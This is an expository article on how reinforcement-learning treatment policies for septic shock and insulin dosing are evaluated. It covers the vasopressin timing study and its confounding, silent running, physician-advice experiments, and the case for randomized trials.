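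The most careful study of this kind concerns vasopressin, a second vasopressor that clinicians may add when norepinephrine, the usual first choice, isn't enough. Guidelines give little help on when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The rule gives an hourly recommendation on whether to start the drug, for up to 120 hours after shock begins. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

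The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was lower (median 0.20 µg per kg per minute, compared with 0.37). Weighted importance sampling favored the rule. The team also compared hours when treatment matched the rule with hours when it didn't, weighting patients to balance their recorded differences. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower with matching treatment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

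A made-up example shows how such a result can arise when the timing of the drug makes no difference. Suppose attentive teams treat 1,000 patients and overstretched teams treat another 1,000. Attentive teams start vasopressin early in 70% of their patients, as the rule recommends, and overstretched teams in 30%. Whether or not they get the drug early, 28% of the attentive teams' patients die, compared with 40% of the overstretched teams' patients. Among the 1,000 patients who got the drug early, 316 die, compared with 364 of the other 1,000. The odds ratio for death is 0.81, although the difference comes entirely from the quality of other care. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

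The reported E-value is 1.46, so a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it made both death and matching treatment about 1.5 times as likely. Making each about 1.27 times as likely would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect. The records did not include the source of the infection or the time when surgeons or antibiotics brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

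The result was also sensitive to analytic choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the association was no longer significant. The team also tested whether matching treatment was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which no treatment should affect. The association was not significant, but the odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), so this check could have missed a bias as large as the main result.

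The size of the estimated effect is another reason for caution. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians to studies of this kind, pooled randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), with low certainty. The guide describes the learned rule's estimated benefit as higher than expected, though it notes that better timing could partly explain this. Patients whose treatment matched the rule also had less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy compared with other patients. Vasopressin may well protect the kidneys, but such a large difference makes it more likely that the two groups differed in other ways.

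The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study, called OVISS, "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" at these decisions than clinicians. The study gives good reason to test earlier vasopressin, but it can't show that the rule would save lives.

Prospective data can also be confounded. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the study did not randomize the responses, and clinicians may have been slower to respond when a patient was hard to diagnose or the ward was busy.

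### Moving to another hospital

Data from another hospital can show whether a policy depends on local habits. In the vasopressin study, clinicians started the drug in 47% of patients at the Boston hospital and 20% of those in the multi-hospital eICU database. The policy recommended it for 87% and 89%, respectively. Following it would therefore nearly double the drug's use in Boston and more than quadruple it in the eICU hospitals, whose records also contain fewer patients treated as the policy recommends.

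Clinicians also added vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses, with a median of 0.14 µg per kg per minute in California and 0.6 in the 18 hospitals of a Pennsylvania health system. Patients on vasopressin were therefore in much more severe shock in Pennsylvania than in California, and a policy trained on patients from one state could wrongly estimate the severity of shock in the other.

Records from different hospitals may also differ in meaning. In the study's data, 1% of the Boston patients and 57% of the Pennsylvania patients were on mechanical ventilation at the onset of shock. All of them had septic shock, so a gap this wide probably reflects when patients enter the databases and how they record ventilation, as well as how ill the patients were. Ventilation was one of the inputs to the rule. If a hospital's ventilator data don't reach the policy, it will treat a ventilated patient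 as one who is breathing without help, and its output won't reveal the error.

Skipping this stage has caused problems for commercial systems. The review that describes TREWS also covers the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert. In an independent test, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Records from another hospital can show whether a model stays accurate in a new population, but Zhao points out that they can't show whether it stays accurate for patients whose treatment its recommendations have changed. The further a policy departs from current practice, the less of it these records can test.

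### Running silently beside real care

In silent running, the policy receives live data and stores its recommendations, but clinicians don't see them. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 08:00 and the laboratory reports the lactate at 09:10. If the database stores the result under the time of the blood draw, the policy can use it at 08:00 in a retrospective study. At the bedside, the policy has only the previous value until 09:10. Silent running will show this delay, as well as broken data feeds and dose entries that nurses complete only at the end of a shift.

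It also gives a first idea of what adoption would involve. A hospital would learn, before showing anyone a recommendation, how many more patients would be on vasopressin and how often the advice would change from hour to hour. Clinicians could review the most surprising recommendations while the patient is still there to examine, and consider things that are never recorded in the chart.

But patients still receive their usual treatment during silent running, so their outcomes can't show whether the policy works. Comparing patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's recommendations with the rest would have the same problem as the vasopressin study. Researchers can use this period to set the rules for the next stage, including who may override the policy and which events will stop the test.

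### Giving physicians imperfect advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system's treatment advice on both patient records and physicians. The system is simpler than most in this field. A neural network finds the 100 most similar earlier records, and the system recommends whichever of twelve combinations of fluid or diuretics and vasopressors had the lowest hospital mortality among them. Because it compares outcomes after a single choice, it doesn't use the Bellman equation, but it is subject to the same confounding. For example, the advice on one sample screen is to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors, but earlier patients who received this treatment may have survived because they were already recovering.

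On the records of 6,928 patients not used in training, weighted importance sampling favored the system over the clinicians. The team then divided the patients by four measures of complexity:

| Patients | System's value minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Difference from the less complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | – |
| Very different treatments looked reasonable | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83, significant |
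| Abnormal results in many organ systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00, significant |
| Many treatments looked reasonable | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78, not significant |
| High SOFA score | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14, not significant |

The study found that for two kinds of complexity, the advice did significantly worse than in other patients. Severity alone made little difference, so these patients were probably harder to advise on because their signs conflicted. The study doesn't show that the advice was worse than the clinicians' decisions in complex cases. The estimate was below zero in three of the four complex groups, but all of these intervals include zero.

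The overall gain of 2.97 is hard to accept as reported. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small additions for changes in organ function. If the gain came entirely from survival, it would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, and more once discounting is included. The comparison between groups is more useful than the size of the gain, though both rely on the same estimator.

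The researchers then ran an experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician read four to six descriptions of complex patients and chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. A panel of five experts, who had not seen the system's advice, had already scored every option from 1 to 7. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of three forms of advice and withheld the advice in one randomly chosen case.

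| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by simply following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They did better than unaided physicians, but not significantly (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). This advantage was smaller in the preregistered analysis, which used the full range of expert scores (odds ratio 1.22, 95% interval 0.89 to 1.67). The experiment therefore gives some reason to hope that advice helps but doesn't establish it.

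Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call advice adaptation. The share of physicians who chose exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8% without advice to 27% with it, and the increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. But when the advice was poor, physicians tended to move to a neighboring option, for example by accepting the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor. These were optimal far more often than options further away.

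This could depend heavily on the cases. The expected 31.8% suggests that the recommendation was among the best options in only about two of the six cases. In the others, adapting it worked because a better option was close to it on the grid. If the best treatment had been at the other end, a physician who moved halfway towards bad advice would have ended up with a worse plan. Physicians could also choose conditional plans, which the system couldn't recommend, such as giving a little fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the patient doesn't respond. In one case, such plans became 24 percentage points more common among physicians who saw the single recommendation.

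A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them look at the case again, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me". That feeling may fade after many recommendations, so the effect could be larger in an 18-minute online study than in routine use. It could also be smaller, because physicians at the bedside can examine the patient and check whether the advice makes sense.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while making decisions about real patient cases with advice from the AI Clinician. Some ignored the system every time, and some accepted at least part of every recommendation. Others either followed or overrode each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation while changing or delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident but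 didn't appear to change how often they agreed with the system.

A trial that records only "followed" or "not followed" would miss most of this. It should record the recommended dose, the dose given, the delay between the two and the clinician's reason for any change. An evaluation from records, by contrast, assumes that everyone follows the policy exactly. In this experiment, that assumption would have made the predicted result for the single recommendation 24 percentage points too low.

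### The few studies in patients

Frost and colleagues found only three prospective human studies among the 50 papers they reviewed, and none was about sepsis. One is the trial of RL-DITR. In the other two, Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) tested controllers for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, and Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

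Before the trial, endocrinologists used the RL-DITR system for 20 patients. When they reviewed its plans a second time, after some practice with the system, they adopted 77.5% of them. The trial enrolled 16 hospital patients for five days. Physicians could refuse the system's recommendations, but they adopted 90.2% of them.

Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last, which met the trial's goal. The share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, while the share of time with low blood sugar hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

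These results are encouraging for a feasibility study, but the trial had no control group. Its patients entered with poorly controlled diabetes and then had hospital meals, frequent measurements and daily attention from specialists. Their blood sugar would probably have fallen under ordinary care too, and we can't tell from this trial by how much. The trial was also too small to establish safety. Even if 17% of such patients had a severe episode, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 16. The team calls for a large randomized trial at several hospitals.

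Insulin policies are easier to test than sepsis policies because blood sugar responds within hours, so physicians can spot a bad dose and correct it the same day. A vasopressin policy for sepsis has to be judged by deaths, which takes far more patients. If it lowered mortality from 40% to 35%, roughly what an odds ratio of 0.81 implies, a trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the relative risk were 0.95, as in the pooled vasopressin trials, mortality would fall only to 38%, and the trial would need about 9,300 patients per group. If clinicians followed only half the advice and the benefit halved as a result, the number of patients needed would roughly quadruple.

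Another problem with randomizing individual patients is that the same clinicians would treat both groups, and after seeing the advice for some patients they might start vasopressin earlier in the others. One solution is to assign whole hospitals to a strategy and have them switch later. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial with this design. Under one strategy, clinicians add vasopressin when the patient's other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute, and under the other they wait until 0.4 µg. Both thresholds are within current practice, and clinicians may depart from them or not use the drug at all.

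VASSPR tests fixed thresholds rather than the learned rule, but its results will be evidence about the rule's main recommendation, to start earlier. If starting earlier makes no difference on average, the 19% reduction in the odds of death will look much less likely. If starting earlier helps, hospitals could adopt the low threshold without any software, and researchers would have to show that the learned rule does better than it.

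Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, which waited for a high lactate, a high norepinephrine dose, or low blood pressure at least twelve hours into shock. None was a simple rule for starting early. The closest check assumed that everyone would start the drug two hours after the onset of shock, and it showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.30). That slightly favors choosing the time for each patient, though confounding affects this comparison too. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings and later expand nationally. A randomized comparison with a simple early threshold should come before the expansion.

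### After launch

The results of a successful trial apply to the patients, staff and guidelines of its time. Zhao recommends that after the trial, hospitals track how often the policy recommends each treatment, how patients fare overall and in particular groups, how often clinicians override the policy, and whether the quality of the data changes. A large shift should lead to a review, a return to the earlier practice or a new prospective test. Suppose overrides rise from 10% to 30% in a month. The policy may have started giving worse advice after a laboratory changed its units, or a new guideline may have made its advice out of date. The override rate alone doesn't distinguish the two, so the hospital would need to investigate.

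The policy also becomes harder to re-evaluate once clinicians follow nearly all of its recommendations, because the new records will contain few patients who received any other treatment. A team that retrains the policy on these records can no longer learn whether another treatment has become better. Near-100% agreement with clinicians won't show that the policy is good either, because the clinicians are following it. Hospitals could avoid both problems by continuing to randomize patients between treatments when the evidence doesn't show which is better.

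### Trials now or later

The argument for moving to trials sooner begins with the uncertainty in current care. Without advice, physicians in the randomized experiment chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient, and fewer than half of their decisions were optimal. Patients already receive very different care depending on who is on duty, and nobody learns from the differences because they aren't random. A trial would remove this confounding, but more analysis of the same records won't.

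Some argue for waiting because the evidence used to justify a trial can be unreliable. Frost and colleagues warn that inflated estimates from binned data could lead researchers to test a poor policy in humans too early. Park and colleagues note that studies with clinicians suggest the recommendations of sepsis policies are "often spurious", even when retrospective measures show lower mortality. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises treating most outputs as hypotheses and testing them prospectively, with a focus on safety, before they guide treatment. A trial that harmed participants could also make hospitals reluctant to test better policies later.

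How soon a trial is justified depends on what the policy can do. Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. In low-risk programs, such as phone messages that encourage exercise, researchers can randomize the same person many times and learn quickly. A trial comparing two vasopressin thresholds that clinicians already use is riskier, but it is justified now because each patient gets care that some hospital would have given anyway. Other policies choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours, and sometimes recommend ones that hardly any similar patient has received. Before a trial, such a policy should go through expert review, silent running and tests of how clinicians use its advice. If it still looks promising, researchers can start by testing the one decision where it differs most clearly from current care.
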